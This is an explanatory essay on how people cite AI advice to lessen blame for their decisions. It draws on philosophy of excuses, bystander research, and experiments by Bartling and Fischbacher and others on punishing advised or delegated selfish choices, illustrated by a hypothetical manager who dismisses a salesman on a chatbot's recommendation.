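# AI advice as a social excuse and the diffusion of personal responsibility

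## What it means to use advice as an excuse

A person uses AI advice as a social excuse when they act on it and then point to it to lessen their blame for the result. The advice may come from a specialised program, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, or from a chatbot. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers who have written about such excuses disagree about how much they lessen blame, whether people ask for advice in order to have an excuse, and whether having one makes people behave worse.

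In a hypothetical case, a manager at a chain of furniture shops has a salesman whose sales have fallen. She pastes his sales and attendance records into a chatbot licensed by the firm and asks what she should do about him. The chatbot recommends dismissal, mainly because of his absences, and she dismisses him that afternoon. Two weeks later, it emerges that most of the absences were medical leave the firm had approved. The spreadsheet marked them with a code, but she never checked what it meant. When the salesman, her boss and, some months later, a court ask why she dismissed him, she can truthfully say that the chatbot recommended it.

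The manager is the decision-maker here because she receives the advice, makes the choice and may have to answer for it. She is also the user, since the advice comes from an AI product. Her three audiences are the people who judge her afterwards. The company that developed the chatbot is the provider, and the firm is the deployer because it gave the chatbot to its own staff to use.

### Excuse and justification

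A person accused of a bad act who says "The chatbot recommended it" may be offering a justification or an excuse. J. L. Austin (1956–57) explained the difference in *A Plea for Excuses*. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

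The manager might justify the dismissal to her superior by saying that the firm bought the tool for this purpose, that the tool reviewed the whole record, and that dismissal was right on that record. Once the medical leave comes to light, she can hardly say this to the salesman. She can instead offer the excuse that she should not have dismissed him but relied on what the chatbot told her. Austin's list of excuses includes having been under somebody's influence, or nudged, and relying on AI advice would be roughly similar. The line between justification and excuse can blur in practice. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, points out that both clear a person of blame, as diplomatic immunity does not, and that it has proved hard to agree on what separates them.

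Austin also warned that few excuses clear a person completely. Most only replace a worse fault with a lesser one, and someone who has broken a dish may have no better excuse than clumsiness. The manager is in the same position, because using the chatbot as her excuse reveals that she did not check its advice.

In *Accounts*, the sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968) applied Austin's distinction to everyday talk. They defined an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior" and divided accounts into excuses and justifications. They sorted excuses into appeals to accident, to biological drives, to a lack of knowledge or free will, and to a scapegoat. "The AI said so" can be a plea of misinformation or a form of scapegoating, depending on how the manager says it.

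Scott and Lyman say that whether an account succeeds depends on who hears it and on what "everybody knows". Friends accept excuses that strangers refuse, and courts don't accept ignorance of the law from anyone. Success also depends on the gravity of the outcome, so people may forgive the carelessness that lets a pet turtle drown but not the same carelessness with a baby. Excuses wear out with use, so someone who blames the traffic every morning becomes less credible. Scott and Lyman add that organisations supply their members with ready-made accounts. An official who tells a client that a refusal is the rule sounds at least reasonable, because everybody knows that people follow rules. If everybody came to know that managers follow AI recommendations, the manager's sentence could sound just as reasonable. Even then, people would reject it if the outcome were grave enough, as courts rejected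 appeals to orders and rules in the trials of Nazi war criminals.

### Felt responsibility, blame and liability

Felt responsibility is how responsible the decision-maker feels, and attributed blame is how much an audience holds her at fault. The manager may feel no responsibility while all three audiences condemn her, or feel responsible when nobody blames her. Studies of AI advice sometimes measure felt responsibility and sometimes attributed blame, and a fall in one is weak evidence of a fall in the other.

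Austin observed in a footnote that the word "blame" mixes disapproval of an act with a view of how far someone was responsible for it. A participant who reports blaming the manager very little might think that the chatbot was at fault or that the salesman deserved it. A single question about attributed blame cannot separate these answers.

Accountability and liability also differ. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and to bear the consequences of their judgement. Liability is the legal duty to pay, or to suffer a penalty, for harm. The manager's superior can demand an explanation and withhold a bonus without going to court. A court can order compensation for a dismissal, but the firm will usually have to pay it, so the manager may be fully accountable at work and legally owe the salesman nothing.

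Responsibility can shift at several stages, starting before any advice exists. The manager chooses whether to ask for advice and how to word the question, and if she already wants the salesman gone, she can word it to favor that answer. That would be blame avoidance, which means choosing an action because it will be easier to defend, even if it is not the best one. When she receives the recommendation, she may feel less responsible for the decision, though nobody has yet been harmed. She then follows the advice or overrides it. When she explains her decision, she picks an account to suit the listener. Her audience then divides the blame among her, the firm, the provider and perhaps the salesman himself.

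Austin thought different excuses point to breakdowns in different parts of what he called the machinery of action. People gather information, size up the situation, plan and carry out the plan, and any of these stages can fail. He thought writers most often overlook the second stage, where someone can have the facts and still look at them wrongly. The manager had the leave codes in front of her, but the mistake was in interpreting them, which she had left to the chatbot.

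The stages happen in order, but expecting a later stage can cause an earlier one. If the manager expects her superior to be lenient with anyone who followed the software, she may have opened the chatbot for that reason.

### Advice and delegation

A person who gets advice still makes the final choice, rather than delegating it to a system that acts in their place. Suppose the firm had set up an AI agent to review attendance every Friday and send dismissal letters by itself. The manager would only have switched it on, and she could say with some truth that she never decided anything about this salesman.

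Writers on AI and blame often cite experiments on delegation as evidence about advice, and vice versa. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which decision-makers could follow or defy the advice, so it applies directly to the manager's case. An experiment in which participants hand a whole task to a machine applies to the case of the Friday letters. The same person might feel very differently in the two situations, and an audience might judge her differently.

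There is a range between taking advice and delegating a decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) refers to a ten-level scale by the engineering researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it makes every decision without human input. A manager who approves two hundred recommendations in a morning is nominally taking advice, but she is close to delegating the decisions.

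Advice can be a prediction of how likely an outcome is or a recommendation about what to do in response. If the chatbot had only predicted a 70 per cent chance that the salesman would miss his next target, the manager would have had to conclude on her own that he should be dismissed, and defend that conclusion as hers. Because the chatbot recommended dismissal, she did not have to draw that conclusion herself.

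### From a crowd of bystanders to a single adviser

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several parties share in an outcome and each feels less responsible for it. The idea comes from research on bystanders. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 people had supposedly watched without helping. The newspaper story was inaccurate, but according to *Bystander Apathy*, a textbook account of the episode, the error does not invalidate the experiments the story inspired.

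Darley and Latané put each student alone in a room with an intercom, for what the student believed was a group discussion. The other voices were recordings. Partway through, one of the speakers seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Among students who believed that nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the victim's voice cut out. The share fell to 62 per cent among those who believed that one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who believed that four others were. Many of the students who did not go for help had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent.

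Darley and Latané offered several reasons. With others present, people share the pressure to help and any blame for failing to help. Each listener can also assume that someone else has already acted. The experiment measured how quickly and how often people acted, and the drop in responsibility is an inference from that. When the experimenters asked, students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had made no difference to them. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that simply asks people whether AI advice made them feel less responsible.

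The part of the bystander explanation that applies to one person with a chatbot is mainly the hope that blame, if it comes, will be shared. The manager cannot assume that somebody else is already dealing with the matter, because the chatbot has no power to dismiss anyone. In that respect she is like the student who believed that nobody else could hear. She also acted, whereas the bystanders failed to act. The chatbot has no salary or reputation to lose, so any blame she shifts onto it either disappears or passes to the people behind it.

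An adviser may also seem more competent than the person it advises. In one version of the bystander experiment, the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward, and all five women tested still went for help. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and fetching help takes no medical skill. People could well defer more to a supposed expert when deciding whom to dismiss, since that decision should take skill.

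*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when parties decide one after another, and each contributes meaningfully, there will always be cases where more than one of them is responsible. This probably does not cover the manager, because she was free to ignore the recommendation, which made the whole decision formally hers. The result would fit better if the firm's software blocked every dismissal that the system had not also recommended.

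### Four terms for misplaced responsibility

Later writers on technology have coined terms for misplaced responsibility, and they differ about where it goes. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a gap that opens when a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. An operator has this control over an ordinary machine, because the manual explains what it will do, but may not have it over a machine that keeps learning in use. His example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which its manufacturer could not have predicted.

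Most of his examples are cases of delegation. For one of them, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he considers having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea in a footnote because the program is meant for places without such an expert. But the manager is in that expert's position, so his argument applies only weakly to her. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects his argument more broadly, claiming that even autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap need not be a problem.

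Elish worries about the opposite error, in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. She calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps, and the press blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the focus on those mistakes drew attention away from the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault. The term fits the furniture manager badly because she had the spreadsheet and an afternoon to read it. It would fit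 if the firm had ordered her to follow the tool and left her no time to check the basis for its advice.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for the habit of handing ethical decisions to an outside party, often an algorithm, and then blaming the technology instead of the people who made or used it. One of her examples is anger at machines for taking jobs, even though companies chose to replace the workers. Of the four terms, this one comes closest to describing what the manager does when she uses the chatbot's advice as an excuse.

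The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an organisational system that leaves decisions to a rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. *Accountability sinks*, a post on the blog 250bpm, retells one case. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels reached Schiphol Airport, near Amsterdam, without import papers. Nobody could send them on or back, and airport staff put them all through an industrial shredder.

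Davies also proposes what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*: people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that law the manager is wholly accountable, since she could have changed her mind at any moment before she spoke to the salesman. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), argues that the belief that the user "ultimately decides" is partly an illusion, because advice steers decisions, especially uncertain ones. It adds that the user can say "I only used a tool" or "it was my decision", whichever suits the occasion. Chatbots' advice does steer people, but so does a trusted colleague's, and few would say that a manager who listened to a colleague had lost the power to refuse.

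### What studies would have to show

Researchers can't easily tell whether people seek advice as an excuse, because a manager who wants an excuse types the same question as one who wants a better decision. They have to vary the circumstances, such as whether anyone will judge the choice afterwards, and see whether demand for advice changes too.

Researchers can more easily study whether the excuse works on audiences. They usually use vignette experiments, in which participants judge a short invented case whose details the researchers vary at random. Because participants can assign blame at no cost to themselves, some researchers instead measure costly punishment, in which participants give up some of their own money to reduce someone else's.

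Having advice as an excuse could change how people act even if every audience rejected the excuse, provided that decision-makers expected it to work or that it eased their own consciences. Audiences could also accept the excuse without it changing how people act. Only experiments that record what people do after receiving advice can settle whether it changes their conduct.

The hardest question is whether the excuse changes norms, so that people expect less checking, less explanation or fewer apologies from one another once deference to AI is ordinary. An experiment that lasts one afternoon can't show this, because it only measures how people behave under existing norms. Evidence would have to come from comparisons over years, or between workplaces where deference is routine and those where it is still rare.

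## Why advice lessens blame, and whether AI advice does so too

The furniture manager could have offered much the same excuse if she had hired a consultant instead of using a chatbot. Economists studied the human version of this excuse first, mostly by letting participants pay to punish someone who had acted selfishly. Later experiments on AI use the same method.

Some firms openly advertise that managers can use their help to avoid blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes the website of the McShane Group, a consultancy for companies in crisis. The firm offered interim executives who would make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Bartling and Fischbacher think ordinary management consultants can serve the same purpose, although they only advise and the client still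 decides.

### Advisers with a reason to please

*Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions* (Coffman and Gotthard-Real, 2019) reports experiments in which participants could punish a decision-maker for acting selfishly. They punished substantially less when an adviser had recommended the selfish act.

These advisers' earnings depended on keeping the decision-maker's goodwill, an arrangement economists call a relational contract, so they did best by telling decision-makers what they wanted to hear. Everyone in the experiment knew this, including the people who did the punishing. The advice still lowered the punishment, even though an onlooker should learn very little from advice that a selfish decision-maker could expect to get whatever the merits of the case.

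Coffman and Gotthard-Real examined two possible reasons why advice lessens blame. Onlookers might take the advice as a sign that the selfish act was necessary. They found suggestive evidence of this when they gave participants a financial incentive to report their beliefs carefully. Advice might also make the act seem less wrong to someone who knows exactly what happened. In further treatments, they found that beliefs alone could not explain the fall in punishment, and that advice also changed how moral the act seemed.

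The difference matters to the manager when her superior learns about the medical leave two weeks later. Until then, he may assume that a consultant would not have recommended dismissal without good grounds, and that assumption supports a justification. He can't keep assuming this once he knows about the leave, so if advice worked only through beliefs, it would stop protecting her just when she needed protection. The effect on perceived morality could remain, since he may still think worse of a manager who came up with a baseless dismissal by herself than of one who acted on a recommendation.

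### What onlookers infer from advice

Attribution theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, offers a reason for this leniency. In this theory, people explain one another's behaviour by something in the person, such as character or beliefs, or by something in the situation, and they judge an act more harshly when it looks free and intended.

When someone acts selfishly without advice, onlookers have little besides the person's character to explain it. If an adviser recommended selfishness, that advice is part of the situation and explains part of the act. If the adviser recommended generosity, the person was selfish despite some pressure the other way, which makes the act look more deliberate. The theory therefore predicts the least punishment after selfish advice, more after no advice, and the most after ignored generous advice.

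*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* also applies the theory to AI. People tend to think that a program has no intentions of its own, and an adviser without intentions should take on less of the responsibility, leaving more with the person who followed the advice. The paper therefore predicts that AI advice will be a weaker excuse than human advice, though it notes that earlier studies found evidence both for and against this.

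### Handing over the choice

Bartling and Fischbacher studied delegation by putting Zurich students into groups of four with 20 points to share. One player, the dictator, could choose an even split of 5 points each, or an uneven split that gave 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to the remaining two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who gained as much as he did from the uneven split. One of the remaining two could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

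Dictators who chose the uneven split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they handed the choice to the second player, who then picked the uneven split, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Together, the two lost about 5.0 points in the first case and 5.3 in the second, so the people shortchanged by the split punished about as much overall but directed most of it at the second player. The pattern held when other participants played the game ten times.

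In another version, the dictator could delegate the choice only to a computerised die, which had a known 40 per cent chance of picking the uneven split. A dictator who chose that split himself lost 4.64 points, while one whose die picked it lost 2.98. Using the die reduced his punishment by a little over a third, whereas delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two thirds. The losers could not punish a die and did not shift the punishment to the second player, so total punishment fell.

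Like the die, a chatbot has no money to lose, but it can assess a case and give reasons, as the human delegate can. If onlookers see it mainly as a kind of die, it should be a weaker excuse than a person.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a way to calculate responsibility. A player is responsible to the extent that their move raised the probability of the bad outcome. Let α be the share of dictators whom onlookers expect to choose the uneven split themselves, δ the share they expect to delegate, and β the share of delegates they expect to choose the uneven split. Before anyone moves, the probability of the uneven split is α + δβ. Delegation changes it to β, and the delegate's uneven choice then raises it to 1. If both moves raised the probability, the dictator's share of the responsibility is

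(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ).

Of the 36 dictators in the main version, 6 chose the uneven split, 10 chose the even split and 20 delegated the choice. Of the 20 delegates, 8 chose the uneven split. If onlookers had guessed those frequencies correctly, they would have put the initial probability of an uneven split at 39 per cent. Delegation would have raised it to 40 per cent and the delegate's choice to 100, so by Bartling and Fischbacher's measure the dictator would bear about 2 per cent of the responsibility. But he received about a quarter of the punishment that fell on the two of them. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that he could have guaranteed the even split and chose not to. Even so, they found that their measure explained punishment across the versions better than measures based on outcomes or intentions.

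The measure can also be applied to advice. Suppose that onlookers expect four people in ten to act selfishly, and that selfish advice raises this to seven in ten. The adviser has added 30 percentage points and a person who then acts selfishly adds the last 30, so each bears half of the responsibility. If the adviser recommends generosity, the probability falls, and a person who acts selfishly anyway bears all of the responsibility, as does a person who acts selfishly without any advice. On this measure, acting selfishly against good advice should therefore be no worse than doing so without advice, whereas attribution theory predicts that it will be worse.

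The measure also depends on whether AI counts as a player. Bartling and Fischbacher assumed that only people, not chance, can be responsible. Onlookers who treated AI advice as chance would therefore not reduce their blame for the person who followed it. Real onlookers are less strict than this, since they blamed dictators who used the die somewhat less.

Delegating a decision can protect people from blame even when the delegate could not have prevented the harm. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013), dictators could pass the decision to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Dictators who did so received less punishment than those who chose unfairly themselves. The intermediaries received more punishment than when the dictator chose directly, but intermediaries who could only start a random draw did not. People seem to blame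 an intermediary for making a choice, even one that could not have helped the victim.

Using an intermediary can also backfire. *Shifting Blame?* (2018) reports an experiment in which decision-makers were punished more when they left it to a spokesperson to explain their decision. Spokespeople tended to express regret, while decision-makers who spoke for themselves more often explained why the decision was necessary. Those affected seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. The manager runs the same risk if she begins her explanation to the salesman by mentioning the chatbot.

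### A costly test of AI advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* reports an experiment in which an AI system or a person gave the advice, the choices were real, and punishment cost money. The researchers first paid 51 people to write two pieces of advice each, one for a selfish option and one for a prosocial option, which helped others. These advisers could earn a bonus if a reader followed their advice. The researchers gave comparable instructions to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading language models.

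Sixty other participants then made the choice. The selfish option gave the decision-maker 100 points, worth £4, and nothing to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The prosocial option gave the decision-maker 60 points and the charity 40. Some decision-makers had read advice to choose one of the options, and others had read none. All knew that strangers would see their choice and could take points away from them.

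The audience was a representative sample of 633 evaluators from the United States. They learned what each decision-maker had chosen, whether that person had received advice, which option the advice favoured, and whether a human or an AI had written it. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment, with every point spent taking three away from the decision-maker. The charity got none of that money. The researchers matched one evaluator in ten with a real decision-maker and carried out the punishment.

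The table gives the average number of points that evaluators spent in each case. The decision-maker kept 100 or 60 points minus three times that number.

| Advice received | Spent on a selfish chooser | Selfish chooser keeps | Spent on a prosocial chooser | Prosocial chooser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 83.8 | 1.92 | 54.2 |
| Selfish, from AI | 4.33 | 87.0 | 2.21 | 53.4 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 | 87.0 | 2.24 | 53.3 |
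| Prosocial, from AI | 6.03 | 81.9 | 1.74 | 54.8 |
| Prosocial, from a person | 6.21 | 81.4 | 1.71 | 54.9 |

(The published average for prosocial choosers with prosocial human advice is 1.17. This looks like a misprint, because the researchers' own regression implies the 1.71 given here.)

AI advice worked as well as human advice as an excuse, although the researchers had predicted that human advice would protect people better. The difference between 4.33 and 4.35 is negligible, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the source runs from about −0.34 to 0.30 points, so any real difference is probably smaller than a third of a point. Evaluators evidently did not treat the AI's advice like a throw of the die.

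However, the excuse reduced the fine only slightly. Selfish choosers lost 16.2 points (65 pence) without advice and 13.0 points (52 pence) after following selfish AI advice. The advice therefore saved them 13 pence out of £4, or a fifth of the fine without advice.

In every row of the table, selfish decision-makers ended up with more than prosocial ones, by about 30 points without advice, 34 after selfish advice, and 27 after prosocial advice. To cancel the selfish option's 40-point advantage, evaluators would have needed to spend about 13 points more on punishing a selfish chooser than a prosocial one. Without advice, they spent only 3.5 points more. Anyone who cared only about money would have taken the 100 points with or without an adviser, so a discount of 13 pence could sway only someone who was already torn or who minded the disapproval more than the fine.

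The averages also include 155 evaluators, out of 633, who punished no one in any of the ten cases. For the 478 who punished at least once, the average fine for an unadvised selfish choice works out at about 86 pence, and AI advice reduced it by about 17 pence. A decision-maker with a single judge, like the manager with her superior, can't know whether that judge is one who punishes.

### The penalty for ignoring good advice

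Advice can also increase punishment for someone who ignores it. Evaluators spent an average of 6.12 points punishing people who had acted selfishly after prosocial advice, compared with 5.41 for people who had acted selfishly without any advice. Attribution theory predicts this extra penalty, but the probability measure leaves it out. Among people who took the same 100 points for themselves, those who had ignored prosocial AI advice lost about 20 pence more than those who had followed selfish AI advice.

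Evaluators may have been rewarding obedience to some extent, but that can't explain the whole pattern. People who chose the prosocial option against selfish advice did lose slightly more than people who chose it without advice, even though their choice had helped the charity. But prosocial choosers lost an extra 0.50 points of an evaluator's money for going against the advice, while selfish choosers lost an extra 1.78.

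So if the chatbot had told the manager to find out what the leave codes meant first, and she had dismissed the salesman anyway, the saved conversation would count against her. She would probably have been better off never asking. A person who asks for advice in the hope of an excuse cannot be sure the advice will provide one.

### Punishment and responsibility ratings

After each punishment decision, evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (decision-maker fully responsible) to 100 (adviser fully responsible). The average was 27, so they held the decision-maker mainly responsible. When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. Evaluators thus saw people who followed the AI as slightly more responsible for their selfishness, but did not punish them more.

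The researchers suggest several reasons for this mismatch. Evaluators may have seen a difference but been unwilling to pay to act on it, or they may have given the ratings they thought looked best. The questions also differed, since the rating scale required evaluators to weigh the decision-maker against the adviser, while the punishment question concerned the decision-maker alone. In a follow-up survey, 34 per cent of those who correctly predicted the punishment results said that punishment should focus on the decision-maker and not the adviser. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the mismatch came from people who never punished anyone, because punishers and non-punishers rated responsibility in much the same way.

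There may also have been no real mismatch. In the ratings, the decision-maker bore 62.2 per cent of the responsibility after human advice and 64.3 per cent after AI advice, a relative increase of about 3 per cent. If punishment had risen in proportion, evaluators would have spent about 0.14 points more on punishing people who followed the AI. That difference is well inside the margin of error, and the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of a whole point.

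Where the responsibility ratings differed a lot, punishment differed too. The decision-maker's share of responsibility was 84 per cent after ignoring a person's prosocial advice and 62 per cent after following a person's selfish advice, about a quarter lower. Punishment was 30 per cent lower in the second case. The analysis of responsibility was not planned in advance, so the small gap between AI and human advisers needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

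### How far the result reaches

Evaluators knew which option the advice favoured and who or what had written it, but they never read the advice itself. The researchers withheld the text to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the wording, so the experiment can't show whether a well-argued recommendation is a better excuse than a bare one. The manager's superior, by contrast, could read the whole conversation and decide whether a sensible person would have believed it.

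Each evaluator also judged all ten cases. Someone who sees an AI case and a human case within a few minutes may decide on principle to treat them alike, while a superior or a juror normally sees only one. Seeing both good and bad advice may also have made the direction of the advice seem more important than it would have if evaluators had seen only one kind. The order of the cases did not affect the results, but randomising the order can't stop evaluators from comparing cases. Having each evaluator judge a single case would better show how an actual audience behaves.

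The choice needed no expertise. Everyone could see who gained and who lost, so the advice could not reveal that the selfish option was necessary. This rules out most of the beliefs channel that Coffman and Gotthard-Real described, so the fall in punishment probably came from a change in how wrong the act seemed or how freely the person seemed to have chosen it. When the facts are complicated, as in the manager's spreadsheet, an AI system might protect its user from blame better because the audience assumes it detected something. It might also protect her less if the audience thinks checking was her job. Judges and doctors have a professional duty to check, and a game about a charity is weak evidence of how people would judge them.

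The comparison with human advice also has limits. The human advisers were strangers recruited online, with no more expertise than the people they advised. An experienced consultant might have been a better excuse than either these advisers or the AI. The instructions described the AI as a program that predicts the next word, "similar to predictive text on smartphones". AI assistants have since become much more capable and familiar. People may now take their advice more seriously, or expect users to know better than to rely on it.

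Finally, the decision-makers in this experiment did not offer the advice as an excuse. The evaluators learned about it from the researchers. A person who brings up the advice herself may face the same suspicion as the spokespeople. The decision-makers also had not asked for the advice, so evaluators had no reason to suspect them of seeking it to avoid blame.

### When the machine does the task

The evidence from experiments on delegating to machines is less clear. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 participants at a German university ten visual logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another person's pay. The delegate was another human for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could raise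 or lower the delegator's earnings by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do after a success or a failure.

On average, people gave a small reward even after a failure, so punishment in this experiment mostly meant a smaller reward. In the group with human delegates, participants who had failed by themselves received €0.73, and those whose delegate had failed received €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. In the group with the algorithm, the amounts were €0.85 and €1.30, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

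The results do not quite support that conclusion. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with doing the task oneself, separately for the algorithm and the human delegate. To show that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to a person, they needed to compare the two groups directly, and they report no such test. An estimate from their published averages and p-values puts the benefit of delegating about 35 cents higher with the algorithm, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in five even if the type of delegate made no difference. The experiment is decent evidence that people are treated more leniently for a machine's mistake than for their own, but weak evidence that the machine's mistake brings more leniency than another person's would.

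Oddly, human delegates gave delegators no protection from blame here, though they gave a lot in Zurich. This may be because only the Zurich delegates were culprits themselves. They chose to enrich themselves at the expense of others, and the people who lost money could punish them for it. The German delegates only got a puzzle wrong, and the person who lost money could adjust only the delegator's pay.

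A 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, two of the three researchers who later ran the puzzle study, points in the opposite direction. People rewarded a delegator less for choosing a machine than for choosing a human, according to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a review of research on delegating moral decisions. The results may differ because onlookers dislike the decision to hand a machine a task that affects others, but still go easier on the delegator once the machine has failed. Or they may differ because the two experiments used different tasks.

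Newer evidence suggests that onlookers care more about the outcome than about who or what made the decision. *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, by Merz and Terrucha, reports an online experiment using a game in which the result can differ from what the decider intended. The experiment varied whether a human or an AI decided, whether the intention was good or bad, and whether the outcome was fair. In the preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on the outcome. Intentions only marginally affected the punishment of human deciders, and punishment for unintended outcomes did not differ significantly between human and AI deciders.

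This fits poorly with attribution theory, which treats intentions as central. Similarly, in the Zurich experiment, a dictator who delegated lost 1.31 points if the delegate chose the uneven split but only 0.24 if the delegate chose the even one, although the dictator had done the same thing in both cases. By the same logic, hardly anyone would have asked the manager why she trusted a chatbot if the salesman's absences had turned out to be truancy.

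## Whether people seek AI advice for cover

Onlookers judge a selfish act slightly less harshly when someone advised it, but people don't necessarily ask for advice to get that leniency. The furniture manager opened the chatbot because she did not know what to do about the salesman. Researchers who study advice usually distinguish between taking it to make a more accurate decision and taking it to share responsibility in case the decision goes badly. Most people who ask for advice probably have both motives, and may not know how much each one influences them.

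### Telling the two motives apart

An experimenter can separate the desire for accuracy from the desire for cover by making them conflict. When the advice is visibly poor, people who want an accurate decision will depart from it, while people who want cover will follow it if doing so protects them. It also helps to compare advisers who seem equally competent but differ in whether they can take blame.

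Another method is to vary what the audience will find out. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes experiments by Mary Steffel and colleagues in which people could make a reservation for their boss or hand the choice to someone else. They handed it over more often when the boss would know who had chosen, which suggests that they feared blame. But even when the boss would never know, they handed over the boss's reservation more often than their own. Steffel concluded that people also delegate because they expect to feel responsible if someone else gets a bad outcome. Cover can therefore mean protection from others' blame or relief from feeling responsible, and the manager might want the chatbot's recommendation for either reason.

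A desire for accuracy cannot explain all such behaviour. *Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) reports eight experiments in which people delegated difficult choices regardless of how much the person taking over knew, which should have mattered to anyone who only wanted the best result. Steffel and Williams attribute the delegation to people wanting to avoid the regret they expected to feel if they made the wrong choice themselves.

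These experiments tested delegating to people, and taking advice should bring less relief than delegating does. Steffel's participants also delegated only to people who had the authority to take responsibility, which a chatbot doesn't have.

### Managers with a bad forecast

*Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) reports an experiment that made the two motives conflict. Managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland each played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. Their pay depended slightly on accuracy and could range from €1.25 to €1.92. If the forecast missed by more than 10 per cent, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters.

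An adviser proposed a forecast, which the manager could adjust. Some managers had a human marketing expert as their adviser and others an AI system, but the proposed forecast was the same and deliberately bad. It came from the formula

next forecast = 0.7 × last year's sales + 0.3 × last year's forecast,

which lags behind when sales are rising, as these were. The managers could see five years of the adviser's forecasts next to the actual sales.

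Some managers had a "blamable" adviser, meaning that they would not have to justify anything if they left the forecast unchanged, however wrong it proved. The other managers had no such exemption. Aschauer and colleagues measured the percentage by which each manager changed the forecast, and took a smaller change to mean that the manager gave the advice more weight.

| Adviser | Blamable? | Managers | Average adjustment | Average error of final forecast |
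|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI system | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI system | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers adjusted the forecast only about half as much when they could blame the human expert, but being able to blame the AI system did not reduce their adjustments. Yet they rated the two advisers as equally competent, trusted them equally, and treated them alike when they could blame neither. The managers apparently had no general dislike of AI advice and found it less useful only as cover.

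The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. In a regression, the effect of being able to blame the human expert is fairly clear (p = 0.008), but the difference between the human and the AI system narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). The extra forecasting error with the blamable human could easily be due to chance. Aschauer and colleagues also dropped 82 of their 225 managers for failing comprehension questions. Of the 143 who remained, 87 had an unblamable adviser and 56 had a blamable one. If the groups started out about equal, the screening removed many more managers from the blamable conditions, and the managers left in those conditions may not be comparable with those in the unblamable ones.

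Managers may also have left the forecast alone because they didn't want to write two sentences for a few cents. Aschauer and colleagues reply that laziness would have had the same effect with either adviser. This is fair, but it depends on the same uncertain difference between the human and AI advisers.

The result is also puzzling because managers got the same exemption for leaving either adviser's forecast unchanged, and they had no superior to persuade. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect superiors to blame a human adviser more readily than an AI system. If so, the managers were following a habit from work that didn't apply in this experiment. The habit may not be well founded at work either, since in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* evaluators punished people about equally whether they followed human or AI advice.

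The managers felt less responsible for the forecast when they had an adviser they could blame, whether human or AI. The AI therefore seems to have eased their sense of responsibility without making them more willing to accept its forecast.

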